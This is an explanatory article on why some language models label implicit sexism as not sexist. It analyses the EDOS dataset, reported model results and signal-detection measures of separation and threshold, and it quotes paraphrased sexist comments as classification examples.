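# Why some large language models label subtle sexism as not sexist

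## What is implicit sexism, and how is a model tested on it?

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large collections of text to continue a piece of writing or answer a request. People also use these models to classify text, for instance to decide whether a social media comment is sexist. Moderators and researchers already rely on automated tools for this because nobody can read everything that users post. A threat to hurt a woman is easy to classify. Other remarks demean women less obviously, such as a joke about wives who cannot drive, a compliment that treats women as fragile, or a claim that discrimination against women does not exist. Some language models label remarks like these as not sexist, although trained human annotators labeled them as sexist.

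Whether such an answer is a mistake depends on what counts as sexism, which scholars disagree on. In *Divided by discipline?*, Dutta, Banducci and Camargo (2024) reviewed 48 studies that measure online sexism and misogyny and found no definition shared across disciplines. They write that computer scientists tend to use narrow yes-or-no definitions and overlook the subtler forms.

### Two ways to divide sexism

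*SemEval-2023 Task 10* (Kirk, Yin and colleagues, 2023) defines sexism as any abuse, implicit or explicit, that targets women because of their gender, or because of their gender combined with another trait such as race or religion. It uses the word "sexism" rather than "misogyny" because misogyny means expressions of hate and would leave out subtler sexism.

Explicit sexism is stated openly, as in threats, insults or dehumanising descriptions of women. Implicit sexism is expressed indirectly, through stereotypes, sarcasm, patronising advice, belittling compliments or the denial of discrimination. *Adaptable Moral Stances of Large Language Models on Sexist Content* (Guo, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who calls homemaking and motherhood a woman's most sacred duty and regrets that careers draw women away from it. The statement contains no insult, and the reader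 has to infer from "sacred duty" that a woman with a career has failed at something.

Social psychologists classify sexism differently, by the attitude behind the remark. Glick and Fiske (1996), in *The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory*, proposed that sexism towards women combines hostile sexism, which is antipathy, with benevolent sexism, an outlook that feels positive to the sexist person. They built a questionnaire to measure both and tested it in six studies with 2,250 respondents. People who agreed more with the hostile statements also tended to agree more with the benevolent ones.

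Glick and Fiske traced hostile and benevolent sexism to the same three sources, and Barreto and Doyle, in *Benevolent and hostile sexism in a shifting global context*, explain how each source has a hostile and a benevolent version. Paternalism can mean dominating women or protecting them. Hostile gender differentiation reserves powerful roles for men, while the benevolent version gives women the nurturing roles. Heterosexual intimacy can lead people to suspect that women use sex to control men, or to believe that a man is incomplete without a woman.

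*Ambivalent Sexism and Religion* notes that the ordinary idea of sexism centers on hostile feeling. According to the research that Barreto and Doyle review, people see benevolent sexism as less sexist than the hostile form, often as harmless or even romantic, and they find men who express it likeable. It still does damage, because people who watch someone treat a female job candidate in a benevolently sexist way infer that she is less competent.

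Implicit sexism differs from benevolent sexism, as the questionnaire items show. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reprints all 22 items, eleven hostile and eleven benevolent. The hostile ones include the claims that women exaggerate their problems at work, that most women take innocent remarks as sexist, and that women who lose to men in a fair contest complain of discrimination. None of these claims contains a slur or a threat, but each dismisses a grievance, which is a typical form of implicit sexism. A denial of discrimination can therefore be both implicit and hostile. Benevolent sexism can also be stated directly, as in the item that men should cherish and protect women.

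Tone and directness are separate properties of a sentence, so a model could fail in two different ways. It could be misled by a friendly tone or miss an unstated premise.

### The EDOS taxonomy

Kirk and colleagues introduced Explainable Detection of Online Sexism (EDOS), a dataset of 20,000 English comments, of which 4,854 are labeled "sexist". The sexist comments fall into four categories and eleven subcategories. The counts below combine the training, development and test portions, and the examples paraphrase ones that Kirk and colleagues edited to make each type clear.

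| Category | Subcategory | Comments | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Threats, plans to harm and incitement | 1.1 Threats of harm | 80 | A threat to kill women who talk back |
| | 1.2 Incitement and encouragement of harm | 363 | A recommendation of rape as a way to discipline a woman |
| 2. Derogation | 2.1 Descriptive attacks | 1,024 | Female footballers are slow and clumsy |
| | 2.2 Aggressive and emotive attacks | 961 | A declaration of hatred for women |
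| | 2.3 Dehumanising attacks and overt sexual objectification | 286 | A comparison of women to animals |
| 3. Animosity | 3.1 Casual use of gendered slurs, profanities and insults | 910 | Telling someone to toughen up, with a slur for women as the insult |
| | 3.2 Immutable gender differences and stereotypes | 596 | Male and female brains just have different wiring |
| | 3.3 Backhanded gendered compliments | 91 | Women are fragile blooms that need cherishing |
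| | 3.4 Condescending explanations or unwelcome advice | 68 | A man explains that his girlfriend does not understand the medicine of her own period pain |
| 4. Prejudiced discussion | 4.1 Supporting mistreatment of individual women | 107 | Women who dress revealingly have themselves to blame for rape |
| | 4.2 Supporting systemic discrimination against women as a group | 368 | Companies need men in charge if they are to run efficiently |

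Real comments are messier than these. One that Guo and colleagues quote from the dataset argues that black women's privilege as women cancels out their disadvantage as black people, because they get more replies on a dating app than white men do.

Guo and colleagues combined categories 3 and 4 into a test of implicit sexism called EDOS-implicit, which contains 2,140 comments. They describe the two categories as "potentially implicit", and the caution is justified because the largest subcategory, casual gendered slurs (3.1), fits poorly. It supplies 910 of the comments, or 43 per cent, and their wording is as overt as any in the dataset. They count as implicit because the speaker uses the slur without meaning to attack women. If the same word were used to attack a woman, the comment would belong in 2.2, one of the explicit types. Whether a comment with such a slur counts as implicit therefore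 depends on the speaker's intention, which Kirk and colleagues note is hard to judge without context.

A model could catch many of the 3.1 comments by reacting to a single word, and the 4.1 example is not subtle either, because it openly blames women for rape. An average over EDOS-implicit is therefore a rough measure of how well a model handles subtle sexism. Scores for the separate subcategories are more informative, but some subcategories are very small. Backhanded compliments, the closest match to benevolent sexism, make up 4 per cent of the set. Subcategory 3.4 has only 68 comments, so one changed answer moves its score by about 1.5 percentage points.

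### How the comments got their labels

Sexism is rare in ordinary online traffic. Kirk and colleagues say the share of abusive content of all kinds may be as low as 0.1 or 1 per cent, so instead of sampling at random, they collected comments from places where they expected more sexism. Half of the comments come from Gab, a social network that presents itself as a haven for free speech, including far-right speech. The other half come from 24 Reddit forums in or around the "manosphere", a cluster of communities that includes incels, pick-up artists, men's rights activists and Men Going Their Own Way. All the comments date from August 2016 to October 2018.

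The team drew 10,000 comments from each site's pool of one million, using six methods to raise the share of sexist material (boosted sampling). Two methods searched for sexist keywords, alone or next to a topical word such as "girl". Another two sampled evenly across the range of scores from an automatic scorer. One used Perspective, a widely used toxicity tool, and the other used a sexism classifier that the team had trained on seven older datasets. The fifth method picked comments on which these two scorers sharply disagreed, which should find both polite sexism and rudeness unrelated to women. The sixth, which supplied half of each sample, combined topical words with other Perspective scores, such as the one for identity attacks.

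About 24 per cent of the comments in the resulting dataset are sexist. By majority vote, annotators flagged 2,098 of the 15,146 non-sexist comments, about one in seven, as abuse of another group, such as racism or antisemitism. A model that reacts to abusive language in general will wrongly label many of these comments sexist.

Nineteen trained annotators labelled the comments. Kirk and colleagues chose annotators who all identified as women, to reduce implicit bias and to give the affected group a part in building the dataset. Each annotator first passed a screening test of 200 comments. Three annotators read each comment and applied written guidelines with definitions, examples and edge cases. They were supposed to follow the guidelines rather than their own beliefs about what is sexist. If the three were not unanimous on "sexist" or "not sexist", an expert decided. For the category and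 subcategory, an expert decided only when no two annotators agreed. The four experts were two women who co-wrote the paper and the two most experienced annotators.

The annotators disagreed on nearly half of the comments in EDOS-implicit, so experts had many labels to settle. Both annotators and experts read each comment without the thread, the author's name or the author's other posts. The annotators lived in the United Kingdom, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the definition and the labels rest on a few, mostly Western and English-speaking, points of view. An EDOS label of "sexist" therefore means that trained women who saw only the comment judged that it fit a particular written definition. The label does not measure how the general public would react.

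### Turning a chatbot into a classifier

An instruction-tuned model is a language model further trained to follow requests. To test one, a researcher writes a prompt, which is the request sent to the model with the comment, and usually restricts the reply to a word or two. The model produces text rather than labels, so a fixed rule then converts the reply into a label.

Guo and colleagues tested eight models this way, all from around 2023, including OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, Meta's LLaMA-2 and a small model from the French company Mistral. Each model classified the 2,140 comments in EDOS-implicit and 1,000 randomly chosen non-sexist comments from EDOS, and scores ranged from near chance to 0.88 out of 1. The researchers had first used 50 comments to choose a suitable prompt for each model, so the prompts differ. Three models received the same wording: "Is the passage below sexist? Answer with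 only one word - yes or no." Vicuna's prompt required a choice between "sexist" and "non-sexist", and Zephyr's required a full sentence. WizardLM's prompt asked whether the passage was sexist or non-sexist without specifying an answer format.

The answer format and the rule for converting answers into labels can change the result. A model given no answer format may write a paragraph that weighs both sides and contains both "sexist" and "not sexist", and then the label depends on the rule as much as on the model. Refusals cause a similar problem. If a model declines to discuss an offensive comment and the researcher's rule treats everything other than "yes" as "no", the researcher ends up counting the refusal as a judgment that the comment is not sexist.

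Jung and colleagues show how to check this step. They asked 17 models how far they agreed with questionnaire statements, a different task that requires similar processing of the replies. They used a search pattern to extract the number of the chosen answer from each reply and counted refusals as missing values. They then checked 100 replies per model by hand and found that this method had worked for at least 98 of them. The main alternative is to use the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible first words of its answer, but they chose written replies because earlier work had found them more reliable.

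Even when the rule for reading a model's answers is correct, the answers can change with the prompt. When Jung and colleagues listed the same answer options in reverse order, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, kept its answer on only 19 per cent of the sexism items, while several larger models kept theirs on 80 per cent or more. Answers to yes-or-no questions about other people's comments may be more stable than answers on a six-point scale, but a score from a single prompt still depends on both the model and the prompt.

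### Counting the errors

Suppose a model judges 100 comments, of which the annotators labelled 25 sexist and 75 not sexist. The numbers here are invented.

| | Model answers "sexist" | Model answers "not sexist" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators chose "sexist" | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Annotators chose "not sexist" | 3 | 72 | 75 |

The model misses most of the sexist comments, although its accuracy, the share of all answers that match the labels, is 82 per cent. Its recall, the share of sexist comments that it calls sexist, is 10 out of 25, or 40 per cent. (Within a single sexist category, recall equals accuracy because every comment there is sexist.) Its false positive rate, the share of non-sexist comments that it calls sexist, is 3 out of 75, or 4 per cent. Its precision, the share of its "sexist" answers that match the labels, is 10 out of 13, or 77 per cent.

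The F1 score combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This calculation gives 0.53 for the sexist class and 0.89 for the non-sexist class. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two, 0.71. Kirk and colleagues use it because it gives a small class as much weight as a large one. A program that answers "not sexist" to everything is right on 76 per cent of their test comments, but its Macro-F1 is 0.43.

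Guo and colleagues instead report a weighted F1, which counts each class in proportion to its size. Sexist comments make up 68 per cent of their test, so the sexist class dominates the score. A program that always answered "sexist" would score about 0.55, which is a useful baseline for reading their results.

None of these figures separates two very different reasons for a miss. A model may be unable to tell sexist comments from harmless ones, or it may tell them apart quite well and still demand a lot before it answers "sexist". Psychologists who study how people detect faint signals have a pair of measures for this. Both use the function z, which converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell) curve:

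d′ = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)

c = −½ × [z(recall) + z(false positive rate)]

Separation, d′, is zero for a model that labels sexist and harmless comments "sexist" equally often, and it grows as the two rates move apart. The answer threshold, c, is positive for a model biased towards answering "not sexist" and negative for one biased towards "sexist". The invented model has a d′ of 1.5 and a c of 1.0. If its threshold were zero and its separation unchanged, it would label 77 per cent of the sexist comments "sexist" instead of 40, but also 23 per cent of the harmless ones instead of 4.

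Kirk and colleagues found the opposite error in people. Before hiring trained annotators, they had 176 untrained crowdworkers label 200 comments, with seven labels for each. The majority vote was right on 96 per cent of the sexist comments but only 4 per cent of the others. The crowd had called nearly everything sexist, so its d′, which measures how well it told the two kinds apart, was zero. The trained annotators' majority vote was right on 96 per cent of the same 200 comments.

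Precision also depends on how common sexism is in the material, which matters for a dataset built by boosted sampling. Suppose the invented model labels 10,000 comments, of which only 1 per cent are sexist, with the same recall and false positive rate as before. It correctly flags 40 of the 100 sexist comments and wrongly flags 396 of the other 9,900, so its precision drops from 77 per cent to 9 per cent.

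### Prompted models and fine-tuned encoders

Most specialised sexism detectors are fine-tuned encoders rather than chatbots given a prompt. An encoder is a type of language model, usually much smaller than a chatbot, that turns text into a list of numbers instead of writing replies. Fine-tuning continues its training on labelled examples until it can assign the labels itself. Kirk and colleagues released 14,000 labelled comments for training and ran a competition on another 4,000. More than 90 per cent of the participants fine-tuned a model on the task, and about 5 per cent used prompts. The winner of the yes-or-no contest combined two encoders and reached a Macro-F1 of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for the organisers' own best encoder.

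The approaches can overlap. One team won the contest to name the right category of sexism, with a Macro-F1 of 0.73, by prompting an instruction-tuned version of Google's PaLM and taking a majority vote over six runs. But the team had tuned its prompt on EDOS data, so its model had learned from the labels too.

The main difference between a fine-tuned encoder and a prompted model is exposure to the labels. The encoder is trained on thousands of passages labeled by the EDOS annotators, so it can learn what they counted as sexist, including casual slurs. It can also learn patterns specific to Gab and Reddit that would not help it elsewhere. A model given only the question "Is the passage below sexist?" has never seen the annotation guidelines and relies on the meaning of "sexist" it learned in training. When it answers "no" to a remark about the need for men in the boardroom, it may have missed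 the implication or applied a narrower definition than the annotators did.

An encoder normally gives a probability for each label, and the researcher can choose how high it must be before a comment counts as sexist. When a model gives only a one-word reply, the threshold is already built in, and the researcher can only infer it from how often the model answers "sexist" to sexist and non-sexist comments.

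## Which models dismissed implicit sexism, and were they blind or reluctant?

WizardLM, one of the eight chatbots that Guo and colleagues tested, labelled about 60 per cent of the comments in EDOS-implicit as "not sexist". Mistral did so for about 19 per cent of the same comments, so the comments themselves do not explain the gap.

A model that misses sexist comments may be blind, meaning that its answers barely distinguish sexist comments from harmless ones, or merely reluctant to answer "sexist". Telling which requires its answers to the non-sexist comments as well as its number of misses.

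The classification test accompanied a larger experiment in which the same models argued for and against sexist statements. Other teams made WizardLM and Vicuna by training Meta's LLaMA further to follow requests. Hugging Face adapted Mistral in a similar way to make Zephyr, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi made Falcon.

Guo and colleagues report each model's accuracy on each EDOS subcategory. Weighting these accuracies by subcategory size gives the following approximate totals for four of the models.

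| Model | Recall on implicit sexism | False positive rate | Sexist comments missed, of 2,140 | Non-sexist comments flagged, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 81% | 7% | 410 | 70 |
| LLaMA-2 | 64% | 10% | 770 | 100 |
| Falcon | 50% | 43% | 1,070 | 430 |
| WizardLM | 40% | 25% | 1,280 | 250 |

WizardLM missed more sexist comments than any other model, but it also flagged two and a half times as many harmless comments as LLaMA-2. If it had only been reluctant to call comments sexist, it would have flagged few harmless ones too.

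### Results by type of comment

WizardLM detected 55 per cent of the casual gendered slurs (subcategory 3.1), where a single word could reveal the sexism, but only about 29 to 34 per cent of the comments in each of the other five subcategories.

Some of these subcategories are so small that chance could move a score by ten points. Researchers often calculate margins of error with a formula that assumes a large sample. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that this formula fails on small test sets and recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, a range for a proportion that remains reliable with few observations. The table gives 95 per cent Wilson intervals for WizardLM, using 31 per cent for all five of the model's lower scores because they are so close together.

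| Subcategory | Comments | WizardLM's recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 Casual gendered slurs | 910 | 55% | 52–58% |
| 3.2 Gender differences and stereotypes | 596 | 29–34% | 27–35% |
| 3.3 Backhanded compliments | 91 | 29–34% | 22–41% |
| 3.4 Condescending explanations or advice | 68 | 29–34% | 21–43% |
| 4.1 Supporting mistreatment of individual women | 107 | 29–34% | 23–40% |
| 4.2 Supporting systemic discrimination | 368 | 29–34% | 26–36% |

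The interval for slurs lies well above the other five, so that gap is real. The differences among those five are too small to interpret. The results show no sign that benevolent remarks were harder for WizardLM than denials of discrimination, although with 91 backhanded compliments the test could have missed a moderate difference.

The same caution applies to the better models. A score of 80 per cent has an interval of 71 to 87 per cent on the 91 compliments and 69 to 88 per cent on the 68 pieces of condescending advice, so two models that differ by ten points on either set may be equally good. Comparing them comment by comment would be more precise because they were tested on the same comments, but that requires the individual answers, not just the percentages.

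Mistral and Zephyr had much more even scores across the subcategories than WizardLM. LLaMA-2 showed the opposite pattern to WizardLM and did worst on slurs. It may have treated a slur aimed at a friend or a man as rude but not sexist, or it may have declined to answer when a comment contained a slur. The percentages fit both explanations.

Slurs make up 43 per cent of EDOS-implicit. Without them, WizardLM's recall falls from 40 to about 30 per cent, while LLaMA-2's rises above 64. The gap between the two models is therefore more than 30 points on the comments best described as subtle, compared with 24 on the whole set.

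### Separation and threshold

Guo and colleagues do not report separation (d′) or the answer threshold (c), but both follow from the recall and false positive rates. For WizardLM, the function z turns a recall of 40 per cent into −0.25 and a false positive rate of 25 per cent into −0.67:

d′ = −0.25 − (−0.67) = 0.42

c = −½ × (−0.25 − 0.67) = 0.46

The table gives the results for all four models. The third column converts d′ into the percentage of times the model would pick out the sexist comment if it had to choose between one sexist and one non-sexist comment. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The last two columns show what the results would be if the threshold moved to zero and the separation stayed the same.

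| Model | d′ | c | Correct choices in a pair | Recall if c were 0 | False positive rate if c were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.35 | 0.30 | 95% | 88% | 12% |
| LLaMA-2 | 1.64 | 0.46 | 88% | 79% | 21% |
| WizardLM | 0.42 | 0.46 | 62% | 58% | 42% |
| Falcon | 0.18 | 0.09 | 55% | 54% | 46% |

Sampling error on these d′ values is about ±0.1. Falcon is close to guessing and leans towards neither answer by much. LLaMA-2 separates the comments fairly well but has a high threshold, so reluctance explains a good part of its misses. Moving the threshold to zero would raise its recall from 64 to 79 per cent but double its false positive rate. WizardLM has the same threshold as LLaMA-2 but separates the comments far less well. Moving its threshold to zero would raise its recall to 58 per cent, but it would then flag 42 per cent of the harmless comments. WizardLM is both blind and reluctant,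 and asking it to answer "sexist" more readily could fix only the reluctance.

LLaMA-2 and WizardLM have lower recall than Mistral mainly because of poor separation. With Mistral's threshold but its own separation, LLaMA-2 would have a recall of about 70 per cent. The threshold therefore accounts for 6 of the 17 points between the two models, and separation for the other 11. The same change would lift WizardLM only from 40 to about 46 per cent, still 35 points behind Mistral, so separation accounts for nearly all of its gap.

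WizardLM's total also combines very different results for slurs and the other subcategories. Its recall of 55 per cent on slurs and its false positive rate of 25 per cent give a d′ of 0.80. In the other subcategories, it caught 29 to 34 per cent, which gives a d′ between 0.12 and 0.26. WizardLM therefore labelled stereotypes, patronising advice and defences of discrimination "sexist" only slightly more often than comments the annotators considered not sexist. On these types of sexism, it did about as badly as Falcon did overall.

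Accuracy alone can hide this kind of difference even when a test is balanced. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on deciding whether to call an external tool, such as a search function, to answer a request. Google's gemma-2-9b and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini reached almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But they needed opposite corrections, because Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it for most requests, including many that did not need it.

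#### When is a threshold too high?

A positive c is not a fault in itself, because the best threshold depends on how common sexist comments are. If a miss and a false alarm count equally, the threshold that produces the fewest errors is

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

where p is the share of sexist comments and ln is the natural logarithm. Sexist comments make up 68 per cent of Guo and colleagues' test, and for a model with LLaMA-2's separation the best threshold there is −0.46. LLaMA-2's actual threshold was +0.46, so it was much too reluctant for that mixture. But if only 24 per cent of the comments were sexist, as in EDOS as a whole, the best threshold would be +0.70, and LLaMA-2 would be slightly too ready to answer "sexist". At 1 per cent it would be +2.8.

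The models had no information about how many of the comments were sexist. A threshold that looks dismissive in a test full of sexist comments could suit a forum where sexism is rare, at least if the moderators consider missing a sexist comment and flagging a harmless one equally bad. Poor separation between sexist and non-sexist comments, however, causes errors in any mixture.

#### What the formula assumes

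The calculation of d′ assumes that the evidence for "sexist" varies equally among sexist and non-sexist comments. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested the corresponding assumption on three small models that answered factual questions, and found that it failed in all 42 conditions. The evidence varied more for correct answers than for incorrect ones, and the imbalance was larger in the two instruction-tuned models than in the base model.

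A version of the formula for unequal variation includes the ratio s of the smaller spread to the larger one:

d_a = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(recall) − s × z(false positive rate)]

With s = 0.6, within the range of slopes Cacioli found for the instruction-tuned models, separation becomes 2.1 for Mistral, 1.4 for LLaMA-2, 0.2 for WizardLM and 0.1 for Falcon. The order stays the same, and WizardLM is even closer to guessing. Sexism judgments may have a different ratio from factual questions, but the gap between the top two models and the bottom two does not depend on the exact value.

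A model whose answers show low separation may still contain information that those answers do not use. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, demonstrated this with a different question, whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Laubrock trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the internal states of six open models and their post-trained versions. On short chat messages the probes had a median d′ of 1.35. The models' own answers to the same messages had d′ values between −1.09 and 0.28, and many of them ordered the texts the wrong way round.

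WizardLM could likewise have internal states that distinguish subtle sexism from harmless remarks, and a test of its written answers cannot rule this out. Either way, those answers give moderators little information about whether a comment without a slur is sexist.

### Why the published scores are hard to read

The scores that Guo and colleagues call weighted F1 match the F1 for the sexist class alone, as recomputed from the accuracies by subcategory. For example, Mistral's published score is 0.88, and its accuracies give an F1 of 0.88 for the sexist class and a weighted average of 0.85.

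This changes the baseline. A program that always answers "sexist" correctly flags all 2,140 sexist comments and wrongly flags the 1,000 others, which gives it 68 per cent precision, 100 per cent recall and an F1 of 0.81 for the sexist class. Its true weighted F1 would be about 0.55. Six of the eight models scored below 0.81. The next table uses the approximate rates above to compare four models with this program and with a coin toss. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of sexist and non-sexist comments that a model labels correctly.

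| Classifier | F1, sexist class | Weighted F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Always "sexist" | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| LLaMA-2 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Falcon | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Coin toss | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| WizardLM | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

On F1 for the sexist class, LLaMA-2 scores lower than a program that labels comments without reading them, and WizardLM scores lower than a coin flip. Neither ranking reflects how well the models tell sexist comments from harmless ones, because this F1 ignores the harmless comments that a model correctly leaves unflagged. When most of the sample is sexist, a classifier can raise its F1 a lot by flagging more comments and loses little through false alarms. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that, in general, a classifier with no information gets its best expected F1 by labelling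 everything positive, and that this score approaches 1 as the share of positive examples approaches 100%.

The ranking also depends on the share of comments that are sexist. If that share were 24 per cent instead of 68 and each model kept its recall and false positive rate, the F1 of the sexist class would be 0.80 for Mistral, 0.65 for LLaMA-2, 0.37 for WizardLM and 0.35 for Falcon. Always answering "sexist" would score 0.39. LLaMA-2 would now be far ahead of that baseline, and WizardLM and Falcon would swap places.

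Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing a classifier by balanced accuracy or the equivalent Youden's J (recall minus the false positive rate), because neither depends on the mix of positive and negative examples. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, they used each metric to choose among three classifiers, then checked which classifier ranked a set of AI models most accurately. They chose the best classifier 75 per cent of the time with balanced accuracy and 62 per cent with F1.

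When researchers use a classifier to compare how common subtle sexism is in two forums, the difference they measure is the true difference multiplied by the classifier's Youden's J. If subtle sexism makes up 10 per cent of the comments in one forum and 30 per cent in the other, researchers using Mistral, which has a J of 0.74, would measure a difference of about 15 percentage points. With WizardLM, which has a J of 0.15, they would measure a difference of 3 points and might conclude that the forums were much the same. This assumes that each model's error rates in both forums are the same as they were on EDOS.

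Balanced accuracy still combines separation and threshold in one number, so it cannot replace d′ and c. A blind model and a very reluctant one could both score near 0.5. The simplest remedy is to publish recall and the false positive rate together, since every other figure in this comparison can be calculated from those two and the mixture.

### How much the prompt could have changed

The eight models did not all receive the same prompt, so the results compare combinations of model and prompt. WizardLM's poor result could be partly due to its prompt, which didn't specify an answer format, or to how the researchers converted its replies into labels.

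Other experiments suggest that the prompt mainly affects the threshold. When Laubrock reversed the order of the two possible answers in the prompt, c shifted by 0.78 on average, while d′ moved by only 0.16. In an extreme case, the base version of the open model OLMo 2 labelled 89 per cent of the short chats as AI-written with one order and none of them with the other. The average shift is larger than any threshold in the four-model comparison above. A different wording might therefore have made LLaMA-2 inclined to answer "sexist" instead of reluctant to, but it would probably not have made WizardLM separate sexist from non-sexist texts as well as Mistral did.

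Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) tested the small model Falcon-7b-instruct on a similar task in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*. They used 16 different prompts to ask it whether 3,480 social media comments were toxic. Human annotators had labelled 17 per cent of the comments toxic. Falcon labelled 78 per cent toxic when it gave only an answer and 92 per cent when it also had to explain itself.

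The reported accuracies allow estimates of separation (d′) and threshold (c), assuming that unusable replies were no more common for toxic comments than for others. Falcon's d′ was about 0.1 with or without a request for an explanation, but the request lowered its c from −0.8 to −1.4. Falcon became much more likely to answer "toxic" but no better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. Its inability to tell the categories apart therefore looks more stable than its bias, since it was close to guessing on both implicit sexism and toxicity but had almost no bias on the first and a very strong one on the second.

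A model can also seem to have a high threshold for sexism because it tends to answer "no" to any question, and "no" happens to mean "not sexist". Dong and colleagues checked for this in their own task by also asking the reverse question, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant the model should act. In 4 of the 16 models they tested this way, the apparent reluctance to act was mostly a preference for the word "no". The other 12 remained reluctant after the correction. An equivalent check for sexism would ask both "Is the passage sexist?" and "Is the passage free of sexism?" Without it, it is unclear how much of LLaMA-2's threshold is about sexism rather than the word "no".

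Guo and colleagues do not explain how they scored refusals and unclear replies. Such replies can be common. Atreja and colleagues could not use about 12 per cent of Falcon's answers about toxicity, even though the question had only two possible answers. If a tenth of LLaMA-2's replies to the sexist comments were refusals that Guo and colleagues counted as "not sexist", its recall among genuine answers would be 71 per cent instead of 64. Several of Mistral's percentages do not correspond to a whole number of comments, given the stated category sizes. Dropping unusable replies from the count could explain this, though there are other possible explanations.

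### The comments and the models behind the numbers

The non-sexist comments were a hard comparison, because about one in seven of those that Kirk and colleagues collected attacks some other group. A random sample of 1,000 should contain about 140 of these. All of Mistral's 70 or so false positives could therefore be racist or otherwise abusive comments that it labeled sexist. WizardLM flagged about 250 non-sexist comments, so confusing other abuse with sexism can explain at most about 140 of its false positives. The other 110 or more must come from the 860 or so comments that don't attack another group.

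Easier comparison comments would have lowered the false positive rates and raised every d′. They would also have changed the threshold, c, which is why Dong and colleagues warn against comparing thresholds from tests with different examples. The thresholds of these four models can be compared because the models were tested on the same comments.

The results also come from 2023 models, and most of the developers have since released several newer generations. Thresholds in particular can change between releases that share a name. Dong and colleagues tested two releases of Mistral-Small-24B and found that one was clearly reluctant to act and the other clearly too ready. Readers can therefore infer little from Mistral's strong 2023 result about where a current Mistral model would draw the line on sexism, or from WizardLM's weak result about current chatbots.

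Guo and colleagues tested only implicit sexism. They left out the 2,714 threats, insults and other openly sexist comments in EDOS, so their results cannot show whether subtlety caused the misses. WizardLM's better score on slurs suggests that overt wording helped it, but many of those slurs were not attacks on women, and it may have missed just as many comments that did attack women.

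## Is subtle sexism harder for models than open sexism?

A fair comparison of subtle and open sexism tests the same model on both kinds of comment, using the same question. Classifiers tested this way in the 2023 EDOS contest missed implicit sexism more often. The evidence for chatbots is thinner. Several of their worst scores come from tests that required them to name the type of sexism, which is a different task from noticing it.

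### What every system missed in the EDOS contest

Kirk and colleagues collected the test comments that all ten of the best systems in the yes-or-no contest got wrong, which came to 162 out of 4,000. Of these, 100 were sexist comments that the systems labelled "not sexist", and the other 62 were non-sexist comments that they labelled sexist.

Of the 100 misses, 41 were animosity and only 9 were threats. Kirk and colleagues expected this pattern, since threats tend to be explicit and animosity often is not. But the test set contains far more animosity than threats, which makes the difference look larger than it is. The share of each category that was missed is a fairer comparison.

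| Category | Sexist test comments | Missed by all ten | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats (explicit) | 89 | 9 | 10% | 5–18% |
| Derogation (explicit) | 454 | 34 | 7% | 5–10% |
| Animosity (implicit) | 333 | 41 | 12% | 9–16% |
| Prejudiced discussion (implicit) | 94 | 16 | 17% | 11–26% |

Threats are about as hard as the average sexist comment. Prejudiced discussion, which includes defences of discrimination, has the highest miss rate, although it accounts for only 16 of the misses. Together, the implicit categories have a miss rate of 13.3 per cent (57 of 427), compared with 7.9 per cent (43 of 543) for the explicit ones. The gap is 5.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1.5 to 9.4. A comment counts as missed only if every system failed on it, so each system missed at least this many comments and probably more.

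Since most contestants fine-tuned their systems on EDOS, the gap could simply reflect how many examples of each category the systems learned from. Comparing categories of similar size gives a rough check. The training data contained 310 threats and 333 comments of prejudiced discussion, yet the systems missed prejudiced discussion 1.7 times as often. They missed animosity, with 1,165 training comments, 1.6 times as often as derogation, with 1,590. The first pair is too small to be convincing on its own, but the two ratios are similar, and the differences in training size are too small to be an obvious explanation for either.

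#### Compliments and jokes

Two of the researchers then read 100 of the 162 comments and judged the systems at fault in 76, of which 52 were misses. Recurring misses included comments that sounded positive, such as the remark that science and engineering can't be hard if women can do them too, and comments that hid a stereotype in a joke, such as one about a smart car that won't start with the wife in the driving seat. The systems also had trouble with irony, slang and rarer insults such as "hag".

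A classifier would struggle with the first two because their insults are implied. The compliment is phrased as encouragement, but it implies that a subject must be easy if women succeed at it. In the car joke, the reader has to connect "smart" with the car's refusal to start to infer that women drive badly or are stupid. Kirk and colleagues point out that subtle sexism need not share any keywords with open sexism, so learning to recognize open insults does little to help a system detect it.

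Rarity may also help explain the difficulty with backhanded compliments, because the training data had only 64 of them, compared with 637 casual slurs. It explains less about stereotypes, which had 417 training examples. The claim that these forms were the hardest is based on the researchers' reading of the errors, not on a measured miss rate for each subcategory. A miss rate for backhanded compliments would have been very imprecise, because the test set had only 18.

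The systems also missed some open sexism. All ten labelled a request for technical advice on how to choke a woman "not sexist", perhaps because it was phrased as a question.

In EDOS, 62 per cent of the shared errors were misses, which was unusual at the time. In HatEval, a 2019 contest on hate speech against women and immigrants, 89 per cent of the errors by the top three systems were false alarms. Kirk and colleagues attribute the difference to the subtle and varied sexism in the EDOS dataset.

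### Hostile and mild misogyny in English and Chinese

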